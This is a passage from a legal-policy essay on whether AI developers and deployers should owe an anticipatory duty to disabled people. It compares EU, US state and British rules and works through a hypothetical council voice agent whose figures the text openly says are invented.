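*Article 9* of the EU AI Act requires the developer (the "provider" in the Act) to manage risks throughout a system's life. The developer must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination. It must reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and test the system before putting it on the market. Like the British duty, this one applies before anyone complains and continues afterwards.

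The article mentions groups only near its end, where it requires developers to "give consideration" to whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate, other vulnerable groups". It does not name disabled people. Developers also choose the measures and thresholds for their tests. If a developer limited only the average error rate, a system could pass while failing a small group much of the time.

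The European Commission's text of *Article 10* requires developers to examine their data for likely biases, take measures against them and identify gaps that prevent compliance. The data must be "sufficiently representative", including of the groups on whom the developer intends the system to be used.

A representative sample can still include too few members of a small group to reveal a problem. The separate rules on bias and data gaps may require a developer to recruit more people from the group, but the technical standards that should clarify this are late.

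The developer also defines the system's intended purpose, and could state that its interview software is unsuitable for people with speech impairments. This would warn employers but leave them to find another way to interview those applicants. Article 13 should make such warnings more common, because a developer's instructions must, where appropriate, include information on how the system performs for particular groups.

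### Permission to use disability data

Testing for bias against disabled people often requires information about who is disabled, and data protection law restricts the use of that information. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, widened an exception that let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The exception now also covers deployers of those systems, and developers and deployers of other AI systems. The bank could therefore use recordings of callers with dysarthria to test its assistant, if it met the conditions.

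The conditions are strict. The organisation must show that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. It must not share the sensitive data, and must delete it once the bias has been corrected. An employer may therefore be unable to send its supplier the recordings that reveal a fault, and a developer may have to collect new ones when it updates the system. For everyone except developers of high-risk systems, the amendment also expressly states that permission to look for bias does not oblige them to do so.

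Another amendment covers companies that build on someone else's system. If an employer turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, it would normally take on the developer's duties. The original developer would have to tell the employer about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Like the British ban on knowingly helping discrimination, this duty depends on knowledge, so a developer that has never tested its system on disabled people would have less to disclose.

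### Accessibility

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* sets out a duty that specifically concerns disabled people. High-risk systems must meet the accessibility requirements of two EU directives, one on public sector websites and apps and the other the European Accessibility Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 80*, part of the Act's non-binding introduction, has a broader aim. It calls for universal design that gives equal access to everyone who uses AI or whom AI might affect.

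Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act* reads Article 16 more narrowly, as applying only to systems already covered by one of the directives. This seems right, since the article refers to requirements "in accordance with" the directives. Consumer banking is covered, but a private employer's interview software probably is not, because the European Accessibility Act deals with consumer products and services.

Even where the requirement applies, it mostly concerns whether people can operate a system. An interview platform could have captions, work with a keyboard and screen-reading software, and still mark down everyone who stammers. Articles 9 and 10 are more relevant to that problem.

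### Who checks the developers?

If a national regulator makes a reasoned request, a developer must show that its system complies. *Article 99* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets the maximum fine for breaking the main rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the regulator, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* sets out. A disability organisation could complain before the system harms a member and without risking a costs order, so it would avoid two of the main obstacles in Britain. Public bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain a developer's documents through the regulator. But the regulator need only take a complaint into account, and a complainant gets no compensation under the Act. The EU's revised product liability rules, which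 apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, count AI software as a product. They cover injury and damaged property, but not discrimination alone.

The EU rule most like the British duty took effect on 2 December 2026 and does not concern disability. The July amendments ban AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They also ban systems not meant for this purpose if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the developer has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. These measures might include filtering outputs or training the model to refuse.

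The amending regulation names women as the main victims. A developer must foresee the harm and take reasonable steps before anyone suffers it. A regulator can judge whether those steps work. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover. The EU has therefore accepted that general-purpose developers can owe a duty of this kind, at least for a narrow and very serious harm.

### What EU deployers must assess

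The European Commission's text of *Article 27* requires some deployers to do their own assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. *Recital 96* gives education, health care, social services and housing as examples of public services. A private employer that uses interview software is not on the list, but it must still follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and assign people to oversee it.

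The assessment must identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they might suffer. This is the Act's clearest requirement to think about groups in advance. A benefits office would have to consider who might struggle with an automated claim, much as the EHRC expects British benefits offices to do.

Article 27 is weaker on what the deployer must do about the harms it foresees. The deployer must describe human oversight and the measures it will take if they occur, including how people can complain, but it does not have to remove a barrier it has found. It must send the results to the regulator. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database that is mostly open to the public, but most private deployers need not publish theirs. The recital suggests, but does not require, consulting representatives of affected groups. The deployer must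 update the assessment only if it considers that something has changed.

In these respects Article 27 resembles the British public sector equality duty more than the anticipatory duty. Its penalties are also lighter than those for the developers' rules, because it is not on the list of breaches that can lead to the €15 million fine. Each member state sets the penalty instead.

### When the EU rules apply

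The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay covers Articles 9, 10, 16 and 27. The amending regulation attributes it to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

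If a developer puts a hiring tool on the market before the rules start in December 2027, they will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Until then, the developer can keep selling the same model to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private ones have no final deadline. This exemption will matter more if regulators don't treat retraining a model as a significant change, since companies would then have a reason to launch before the rules start.

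### Colorado's repealed duty

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) came closest to an American anticipatory duty for AI. It required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful disparate impact as well as deliberate bias. Disability was among the protected characteristics. Deployers, including employers, had a similar duty. HR Dive reported that they would have to run a risk management programme and assess each system every year and within 90 days of modifying it.

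The law was weaker than the British duty because only the attorney general could enforce it, and a company that had done the required paperwork would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. It was stronger in that it also covered developers that never dealt with the public.

Governor Jared Polis reluctantly signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024. According to Health Law Advisor, he objected that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated results "regardless of intent". His description is doubtful for disability law, since the ADA's ban on criteria that screen out disabled people does not depend on intent.

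Colorado's AI Act never took effect. The state postponed it from February to June 2026, industry criticised it, and the AI company xAI challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026 Governor Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to fears of over-regulation, also reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's delay of its own AI rules.

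Colorado's replacement for its AI Act covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. The new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the law also drops the annual assessments, though companies must still keep records and disclose their use of such tools.

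Colorado has in effect replaced an anticipatory duty with a reactive one, because most of the new protection begins after a refusal. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that people can then ask for the personal data behind the decision, correct mistakes in it and request a "meaningful human review". This could help an applicant whom software rejected because of a gap in employment caused by illness. But the software will treat the next such applicant the same way, and each has to know enough to ask.

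The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 for each violation, but until 2030 must first give the company 60 days to fix it. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189* also specified how courts should divide fault between developer and deployer in discrimination cases, which could help claimants like Derek Mobley.

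### Hiring rules in California and New York City

California instead added automated decisions to its existing employment discrimination rules. Since October 2025, the state's regulations have made clear that an employer must not use an automated system that discriminates against an applicant, or a class of applicants, because of a protected characteristic. Under the regulations, a tool that measures reaction time or analyses tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate against disabled people, and the employer may need to offer an accommodation, such as a different kind of assessment. A company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf can count as the employer's agent, which is close to Judge Lin's reasoning in *Mobley*.

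The regulations do not require employers to test for bias, but a judge can consider whether the employer tested the tool, how recent and thorough the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about it. An employer that had tested only for race and sex would gain little from those results in a disability case. This gives employers a reason to test, though an employer that finds a problem and ignores it will be worse off.

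Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. But the audit compares results only by sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected every disabled applicant could pass. The auditor may also leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is reasonable statistically, since a ratio based on a handful of people means little, but it excuses employers from comparing results for the smallest groups, whose results are the most likely to be hidden by those of other applicants.

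### Laws for the most powerful models

Three states have laws for frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. They require large developers to think ahead about harm, publish how they manage it and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

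These laws address catastrophic harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few causes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. New York and Illinois take a similar approach.

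Discrimination isn't among these risks. A voice system that failed millions of disabled people over several years would not qualify, because the harm would come from many small incidents, few of which would cause physical injury. A frontier developer could comply with all three laws without testing its model on anyone with a speech impairment. Still, the laws show that legislators are willing to make developers look for harm that nobody has yet suffered.

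The EU's rules for the largest general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, give developers more discretion. The rules define "systemic risk" to include harm to fundamental rights, but the code of practice that most large developers follow concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

### Britain

Britain has no general AI statute. A 2023 government white paper asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including fairness, but gave the principles no legal force. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not yet passed any. Central government departments must publish records of the algorithmic tools they use, though only as a matter of policy, so a citizen cannot sue over a missing record.

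The Law Commission is reviewing whether product liability law is suited to AI. For now, the duty to foresee harm to groups comes from the Equality Act and data protection law. Neither imposes a general duty on developers towards the people their customers serve.

British developers that sell high-risk systems in the EU will have to comply with the AI Act. Disabled people in Britain may benefit if a company sells the same tested version at home, but they will have no right to it.

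### The laws side by side

California's hiring rules are the only AI rules in the table under which, like the British duty, results matter and the affected person can sue. They cover employment, where the British duty is only reactive.

| Law | Who is bound | Trigger | Outcome or paperwork | Who must prove what | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British anticipatory duty | Service providers, public bodies, schools and universities | Foreseeable disadvantage to disabled people | Outcome | Claimant shows the disadvantage and suggests a step; organisation shows that the step was unreasonable or already taken | Disabled people who suffer the disadvantage; EHRC |
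| EU AI Act, developers' duties | Developers of high-risk systems | Putting a system on the market, from December 2027 | Both: documented checks, and risks low enough to be acceptable | Developer shows compliance when the regulator asks | National regulators; anyone can complain |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | First use of a high-risk system, from December 2027 | Paperwork | Deployer sends its assessment to the regulator | National regulators; anyone can complain |
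| Colorado's 2024 law, repealed before it took effect | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Foreseeable discrimination | Reasonable care, which paperwork helped to show | Attorney general would have had to show a lack of care | Attorney general |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Developers and deployers of tools that influence important decisions | Use of the tool; further rights after a refusal | Mainly paperwork, plus human review on request | Attorney general shows a breach | Attorney general |
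| California's hiring rules | Employers and their agents | Use of a tool that discriminates | Outcome, with testing as evidence | Applicant shows discrimination; employer justifies a tool with unequal effects | Applicants; state civil rights agency |
| New York City's audit law | Employers and employment agencies | Use of certain hiring tools | Paperwork | City shows that the audit or notice is missing | Mainly the city |
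| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Large developers of the most powerful models | Risk of catastrophe | Mainly paperwork | State shows a breach | State authorities |

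## How would an anticipatory duty for AI work?

A British council that answers its phones with an AI voice agent already has an anticipatory duty to disabled callers. The company that built the agent usually has no such duty, and a bank using the same agent has no duty to test it for bias. An anticipatory duty for AI could cover developers and require private companies to test for bias.

Parliament could do much of this by amending the Equality Act. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, recommends updating discrimination law to cover algorithmic decisions instead of writing separate rules for AI. Nobody seems to have published a complete design for an anticipatory duty for AI, but campaigners, trade unions and researchers have proposed many of its parts.

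### Who would owe it?

Several proposals cover both developers and deployers. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2023), an American campaign group, wrote a model bill that would make both evaluate a system before use, assess its impact and take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also ban "off-label" use, meaning use for a purpose the system was not built for. According to the ACLU of Oregon, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill in the US Congress, would also apply to both. In Britain, the Institute for the Future of Work's *An Accountability for Algorithms Act* (2020) proposed a law requiring preventive action from the first design to everyday use.

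A simpler choice is to extend the duties of organisations that discrimination law already covers. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *What is a positive duty to eliminate disability discrimination* describes a plan that would require employers, education providers and everyone else with responsibilities under Australia's Disability Discrimination Act to look for risks and remove barriers before anyone complained. The duty would cover employers, whom the British anticipatory duty leaves out, but not a developer that only licenses its software to them.

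*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a landlord who chooses an AI tenant-screening tool with poor safeguards and a foreseeable disparate impact is negligent, regardless of any fault by the supplier. This is a reason to hold deployers responsible for what they buy, but it puts only indirect pressure on developers. A council can refuse to buy a bad voice agent but cannot retrain it, and every agent on the market may have the same fault. It therefore makes sense for both deployers and developers to owe the duty, each for what they control.

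The duty should fall on organisations, not their staff. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes a worry among trade unions that workers could be blamed for discrimination by an employer's AI system that they could neither predict nor control.

### Which groups would it protect?

The duty could extend beyond disability, since a voice agent may also misunderstand people with strong accents. Limiting it to disability would be easiest, because the law already lets organisations treat disabled people more favourably. *Extending Reasonable Adjustments* argues that employers should have to make adjustments for every protected characteristic, and that the duty should be more proactive, because a duty that waits for individual requests will change little. Palmirotta also sees room in European law to extend accommodation beyond disability.

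Krupiy (2024), in *The Need to Update the Equality Act 2010*, wants Parliament to rethink what counts as a protected characteristic, after consulting the people affected. She cites an experiment in which language models rated people who said "she been pulling" as less intelligent than people who said "she's been pulling". Dialect speakers may be able to rely on the law against race discrimination. Krupiy is more concerned about people whom AI penalises for something that resembles a protected characteristic but is not on the Act's list.

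An open-ended list would protect more people, but organisations cannot plan for a group that nobody has described. A workable compromise would be to cover the existing protected characteristics and have a regulator publish a list of the groups that evidence shows to be at risk in each common use of AI. For voice systems, these would include people with dysarthria, people who stammer and people with some regional or foreign accents. If the list were only a minimum, organisations would still have to consider other groups they ought to foresee, so an outdated list would do less harm.

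The law should define groups by the difficulty they face, as the county court did in *Asiimwe*. For testing a telephone line, "people whose disability affects their speech" is more useful than a list of diagnoses.

### What would set it off?

Some laws cover only listed systems. The EU's high-risk list would leave out most telephone lines, and for systems outside it the AI Act leaves the prevention of accessibility problems to voluntary codes of conduct. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) criticises this, pointing out that a quarter of adults in Europe have a disability. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that even for many high-risk systems, including private educational AI and commercial biometrics, deployers do not have to assess the effect on people's rights. The British duty avoids these problems because it depends on whether a disadvantage is foreseeable, whatever the technology.

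Foreseeability causes a different problem for AI, since an organisation that had never tested its system could say it did not know about a fault. The duty would therefore need to treat as foreseeable anything that reasonable testing would have revealed, so that a developer could not reduce its legal risk by not testing.

The duty should begin before an AI system is in use. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the public sector equality duty already applies when a public body buys a system. That is the best time to ask questions, because the body can still choose another supplier or write conditions into the contract. For a developer, the equivalent time is before it releases a system or a major update.

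### Which steps would be reasonable?

The factors in the Services Code, such as cost, effectiveness and resources, would suit AI well enough, but organisations would also need examples. In the Australian state of Victoria, employers must already take "reasonable and proportionate measures" to eliminate discrimination, including discrimination by AI. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decisions, suggests that such measures could include keeping a human in the hiring process and paying for regular independent audits, but says that employers lack clear guidance on what the duty requires.

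One helpful principle would be that common practice is no excuse. *Operational Agency* cites *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. The court held that a precaution can be necessary even if most of the industry does without it. On that reasoning, if a voice agent gave users no way to reach a person, its developer could not defend this by showing that its rivals' agents didn't either.

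People should also be able to bypass the system. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025) endorses an earlier call for AI that people can interpret and override, and whose output disabled people can check for themselves. It also recommends standards for testing algorithms for accessibility errors.

The duty would continue after launch. Lambeth told the county court in *Asiimwe* that it reviewed its housing policy every couple of years. That would be too slow for a system that its developer updates every few months. Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work told MPs, in evidence reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that monitoring should be continuous "because AI changes". A sensible rule would require a review at least once a year, and also after any major update, change of use or series of similar complaints.

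### Who would prove it, and who would enforce it?

A caller usually knows only that the call failed, so the burden of proof would have to shift to the organisation early, as it does under the Equality Act. Organisations could also have to disclose their results for each group, and if they had none, a court could assume the results would have been unfavourable.

The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, has drafted an amendment to the Equality Act for high-risk decisions at work. To defend a claim, an employer would need to have audited the AI system and monitored its safeguards, and other companies in the supply chain could still be liable. This would encourage testing, but if an audit is a complete defence, a rejected applicant could have no claim against an employer whose audit missed the problem. Treating an audit only as evidence, as California does, would be closer to the British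 duty, which focuses on outcomes.

People bringing individual claims would face the same costs as they do now, so a regulator would need a larger role. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests that equality bodies could require public bodies to discuss planned AI projects with them in advance, employ enough legal and technical experts, and check regularly for discriminatory effects. It also calls for a standard method for assessing the impact of AI on human rights. In Britain most of this work would fall to the EHRC, which could not do it on its present budget.

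Binns and Kirkham want disabled people's organisations to evaluate AI systems, influence policy and support group legal action. British data protection law lets non-profit organisations use data about disability to support people with a particular condition. A stammering charity might therefore be able to keep recordings from volunteers and test a developer's system on them without sharing them with the developer. Such groups can also go to court. In 2020 Dutch digital rights groups and trade unions persuaded a court that SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful. But few disability charities could do any of this without funding, which would most obviously come from the organisations whose systems they test.

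### A council's voice agent

Voice agents are already replacing people on public telephone lines. In November 2026 a British company launched one that takes repair calls and fly-tipping reports for councils and housing associations outside office hours (Loc, 2026, *AI phone system handles tenant repairs for housing providers*). *New AI system set to triage non-emergency police calls* (Baldock, 2026) describes another that will redirect callers to the right agency. KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* reports that an emergency centre in Utah planned to start using one for routine calls on 4 December, with trained dispatchers still answering 911 calls.

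Suppose a council replaces its telephone operators with a voice agent that takes 100,000 calls a year (all figures here are invented). One call in 100 comes from someone with impaired speech. The agent fails on 40% of these calls and on 5% of all others. So 400 of the 1,000 calls from people with impaired speech fail, when only 50 would at the general rate. Staff might not notice, since only about eight of the roughly 100 failed calls each week would come from this group.

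The figures are plausible, though a real council would have to measure its own. Alsayegh and Masood give an estimate of 170 people with dysarthria per 100,000, well below one in 100. But impaired speech also includes conditions such as stammering, and disabled people may ring a council more often than others because it arranges social care and housing. The 40% is harder to check, because a call can succeed even if the agent gets some words wrong, such as hearing "medication" instead of "medicine". But the recordings that Alsayegh and Masood tested came from headset microphones with little background noise, and telephone calls may be harder to transcribe.

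In legal terms, the council's practice is to make callers tell a machine aloud what they want before they can reach a person. The class is people whose disability affects their speech. The practice puts them at a substantial disadvantage because their calls are eight times as likely to fail. The council could take several steps, or ask its developer to take them. The costs and effects in this table are also invented, and the effects overlap.

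| Step | Who can take it | Failures it might resolve, out of 400 | First-year cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to a person after two failed attempts | Council, if the agent can transfer calls | 300 | £20,000 | Misses calls that the agent wrongly records as successful |
| Text messages or web chat | Council | 100 | £10,000 | Many people with dysarthria also find typing difficult |
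| Testing by 60 people with impaired speech | Developer or council | None directly | £8,000 | Finds faults but does not fix them |
| Retraining on impaired speech | Developer | 200 | £150,000, or £3,000 for each of 50 customers | Takes months and could cause new errors |

The transfers would cost £20,000 a year because they would be open to all callers, not only disabled ones. The agent fails on 5,350 calls a year in all. If it notices three-quarters of those failures, staff will take about 4,000 extra calls, at £5 each. The council could save money by transferring only people with impaired speech, but the agent would then have to guess who was disabled. Binns and Kirkham cite researchers who call that kind of guess an "ethical minefield".

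The council would find it hard to call this cost unreasonable. If a call costs £5 when a person answers it and 50p when the agent does, the agent saves £450,000 a year, and the transfers would cost less than 5% of that. Letting every caller press a key at the start to reach a person would help more people with impaired speech. But if one caller in five pressed it, the cost would be £100,000, and the council could reasonably prefer automatic transfers if they worked.

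Automatic transfers would miss about 100 of the 400 failed calls because the agent would not detect that it had misheard the caller. It might record the wrong address and end the call. The council could reduce these errors cheaply by having the agent read the details back and ask the caller to press 1 if they are correct. Any other response, including silence, would transfer the call to a person.

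The text route would help fewer people, but it is cheap and would also serve deaf callers. An adjustment does not have to be likely to work, and Binns and Kirkham cite an employment case in which a tribunal accepted that a prospect of success was enough. Testing matters mainly because it would show the council before launch how much it needed the other steps. A test with sixty people could easily distinguish a 40% failure rate from a 5% one, though it could not measure the rate exactly.

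Retraining is the only step in the table that improves the agent itself. A reasonable guess is that it would halve the failure rate, since Moure and colleagues cut one speech model's word errors by about half this way. But the council cannot retrain the agent, and a caller who asked a court to make the council buy a better one might fail. The trial judge in *Asiimwe* thought a challenge to how Lambeth procured housing belonged in judicial review, and a court might say the same about software procurement. A caller would do better to ask for a transfer to a person.

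### What would the council have to show?

Suppose a man with Parkinson's disease rings three times to report that his heating has failed. Each time the agent records the wrong address, and nobody comes. He sues, arguing that the agent should have put him through to a person. The council replies that its policy is to do that after two failed attempts.

The policy covers the whole class, so the council has a defence if the policy was reasonable and worked. But as Williams reasoned in *Asiimwe*, an organisation in this position should explain why its system failed the claimant and whether it fails other people too. The agent's records would be of little help, because they would show three successful calls. They might even harm the council's case by showing that the transfer policy could not catch this kind of mistake. The council would need other evidence:

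- the results of tests by people with impaired speech before launch, and what the council changed because of them;
- how many callers the agent transferred, how long they waited and how many gave up;
- the results of test calls since launch, including after each update;
- recordings of the man's calls, or a good explanation of why it has none;
- complaints about misheard calls, and what staff did about them.

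The organisation running the phone line would not have to check every call, just as Lambeth did not have to monitor everyone it housed outside the borough. It could pay some of the original testers to ring the line every few months. This would reveal more than checking calls at random, since a sample of 200 would include only about two from people with impaired speech.

This evidence would be useful even if nobody sued. A council that tested the agent would probably find the address problem in the first week and could fix it by adding the read-back.

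### What should developers and deployers each do?

If 50 councils bought the same agent and each spent £8,000 on the same test, they would spend £400,000 to learn much the same thing. The developer could run the test once and give them all the results. *It's complicated* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act is aimed mainly at developers and only secondarily at deployers. That focus suits this kind of testing, but the developer cannot see what happens after a call.

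| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| What only it can do or see | Retrain the agent, compare versions before release and find out whose speech was in the training data | Who calls and why, and which calls lead to complaints, repeat calls or missed repairs |
| What it should pass on | Error rates by group, how many people it tested, groups it did not test, and notice of updates | How it uses the agent, which settings it has changed, and the failures it finds |

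Suppose the developer releases an update that makes the agent reply faster. It now interrupts people who stammer when they pause, and the failure rate for callers with impaired speech rises from 40% to 50%. That is 100 more failed calls a year, but it would raise the council's overall failure rate only from 5.35% to 5.45%. Only the developer knows about the update in advance, so it should repeat its tests and send customers the results before releasing it. The council should then make its own test calls, because its callers or settings may differ from those in the developer's tests.

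Developers can also build some of this planning into the product. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats planning ahead as mainly the deployer's job, but leaves open whether developers should share it by supplying systems with built-in ways to pass a problem to a person. A developer could sell the voice agent with transfers switched on, so that a council would have to decide to turn them off and be able to defend that decision.

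Recordings of failed calls would help the developer most, but they contain personal data and may reveal a caller's disability. The council could ask callers for permission to share them, or it could send only a description of each fault. Binns and Kirkham suggest that independent bodies, such as data trusts, could hold disability data for testing, which would keep it out of the developer's commercial work.

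Responsibility could depend on what each party controls. If the agent could not transfer calls, the developer would be at fault for selling it to answer a public line, and the council for buying it. If the council switched transfers off to save money, only the council would be at fault. The developer would be responsible for defects it found and did not disclose. If it bought the speech recognition from a larger company, that company would need to give the developer its test results.

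A caller cannot be expected to work out which of these companies caused the failure. The simplest rule would let the caller sue the council, make the council pay if it had not taken reasonable steps, and let it recover a share from the developer. If only the developer was at fault, the caller would need a direct claim against it, which British law does not clearly provide.

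## Where does the comparison break down?

A council's phone line suits an anticipatory duty unusually well because it does one job and researchers have already measured the failure most likely to exclude disabled callers. Many AI systems have neither advantage, and some cause worse harm than a failed call.

### Can a general-purpose model have reasonable steps?

Sedley could ask whether wheelchair users were able to reach platform 1 because everyone who used the platform wanted the same thing. People use a general-purpose chatbot to draft complaints, plan meals or understand a blood test. The company that trained it cannot list its users or their purposes in advance, so it can hardly say which steps would make the service accessible.

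Testing every use would be impractical. Suppose a developer tests only 50 common uses with 20 groups of disabled people. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, it would need about 59 tests without a failure for each combination, or 59,000 in all, and would have to repeat them after every major update.

The best reply is that most of these combinations share a few barriers. If the voice mode mishears people with dysarthria, it does so whether they want a recipe or a train time. A developer can therefore test the ways people interact with the model, such as speech, images and the app, instead of every use. If the voice mode might mishear four groups, 59 tests for each group make 236 in total. Similarly, a shopkeeper does not know why a wheelchair user wants to come in but can see the step. Binns and Kirkham also mention other researchers' idea of sending people who stammer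 or have slurred speech to a separate model tuned to their speech. If users chose this in the settings, the developer would not have to guess who was disabled.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the content of answers. An employment tribunal accepted in 2013 that a peanut allergy could be a disability, so a meal planner that ignores a user's allergy may endanger a disabled person. No developer could check all such advice for every condition. A business that turns the model into a meal planner has chosen a use and can test how it handles allergies, but when a developer offers a chatbot directly to the public, no deployer has narrowed its use in this way. Reasonable steps would then probably cover only the most common and most dangerous uses, and courts would have little guidance on the rest.

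### What if nobody has named the group?

Designers know how wide a doorway should be because people have measured wheelchairs for decades, but developers have no comparable knowledge about AI. A lender that thought only about ramps and Braille would miss some of the ways its software could disadvantage disabled people. Binns and Kirkham describe lenders whose models learned that applicants who use capital letters correctly are more likely to repay a loan. Such a model could mark down people with dyslexia, whose use of capitals may have no connection with whether they repay. Software that identifies people by how they type may also not work for someone born with fewer than five fingers on a hand.

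But the duty does not require anyone to predict how the harm will happen. The lender need only foresee that people with dyslexia may write differently, and that a system that scores writing may treat them worse. It can then test the system on applications they have written. The duty also grows with knowledge, as in the EHRC's example of the library that rejected poor text-to-speech software. Now that the capital letters example is public, another lender would find it hard to call the problem unforeseeable. Most of the AI failures that researchers have documented affect groups that developers could have named in advance, such as cane users, people who stammer and people with dark skin.

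An AI system can harm a group that has no name. A hiring model, for example, might mark down people who have held several short jobs in different towns, a group that no law or charity recognises. A developer cannot recruit testers from a group it cannot describe. It can collect the system's mistakes and look for what the affected people have in common, but by then the system has already harmed them. The anticipatory duty would do little for those first victims, and no other duty based on foresight would do much better.

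### Would the duty carry over to race and sex?

Disability law can require adjustments because it does not require identical treatment. Susan Archibald, a road sweeper for Fife Council, became almost unable to walk after an operation. The council made her compete for office jobs, and she applied for more than 100 without success. In 2004 the House of Lords held that the council might have had to give her a suitable job without making her compete. Binns and Kirkham quote the court's explanation that the law "necessarily entails an element of more favourable treatment".

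An employer that gave a woman or a Black applicant a job in this way would generally break the law, because the Equality Act sets tight limits on "positive action" for other groups, especially in employment. If Parliament extended the adjustment duty to every protected characteristic without changing those limits, the Act could require treatment that it also forbids.

How much this matters depends on whether an adjustment takes something from someone else. If a developer improves its voice agent's understanding of Nigerian accents, no other caller loses anything, and a council can offer everyone a transfer to a person. In hiring, though, giving one applicant the job means rejecting another. An employer may not raise a woman's score because she is a woman, so it would have to change the system for everyone, for example by dropping a criterion that lowers women's scores and does not predict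 job performance.

An anticipatory duty for race and sex could require organisations to test their systems and to correct or drop faulty criteria, but not to make exceptions for individuals. The ban on indirect discrimination already works this way, though it does not expressly require anyone to look for problems first. The new duty would be weaker than the one for disability, but it would still cover recognition errors like those in *Bridges*.

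### What has happened to disparate impact in the United States?

In the United States the objection goes further, because the federal government now opposes most liability for unequal effects. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from civil rights enforcement. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law, sets out the legal argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main ban on race and sex discrimination at work. The office argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it.

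Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters had outscored other candidates and the city feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself race discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

In the office's view, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Almost any AI screening tool would pass this test because it saves recruiters time. Claimants would also have to produce evidence of an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. Under the British adjustment duty, most of that burden would fall on the organisation.

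The office also treats a race-neutral step as discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, an employer could break the law by adjusting a hiring model to choose more Black applicants. But in *Ricci* the Supreme Court said that employers may consider, before using a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. This supports acting early, since checking a model before launch carries less legal risk than throwing out its results afterwards.

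The Supreme Court may soon make this riskier for public bodies. In *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, Balingit (2026) reports that parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, say the district designed a race-neutral admissions policy for four selective schools to admit more Black and Latino children at the expense of Asian Americans. A lower court dismissed the case because Asian American children were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether a group in this position must show disproportionate harm. If it doesn't have to, a city that changed an AI system to narrow a racial gap could face claims from groups that still did well under it. The case could also affect employment, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

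Federal agencies have meanwhile moved quickly:

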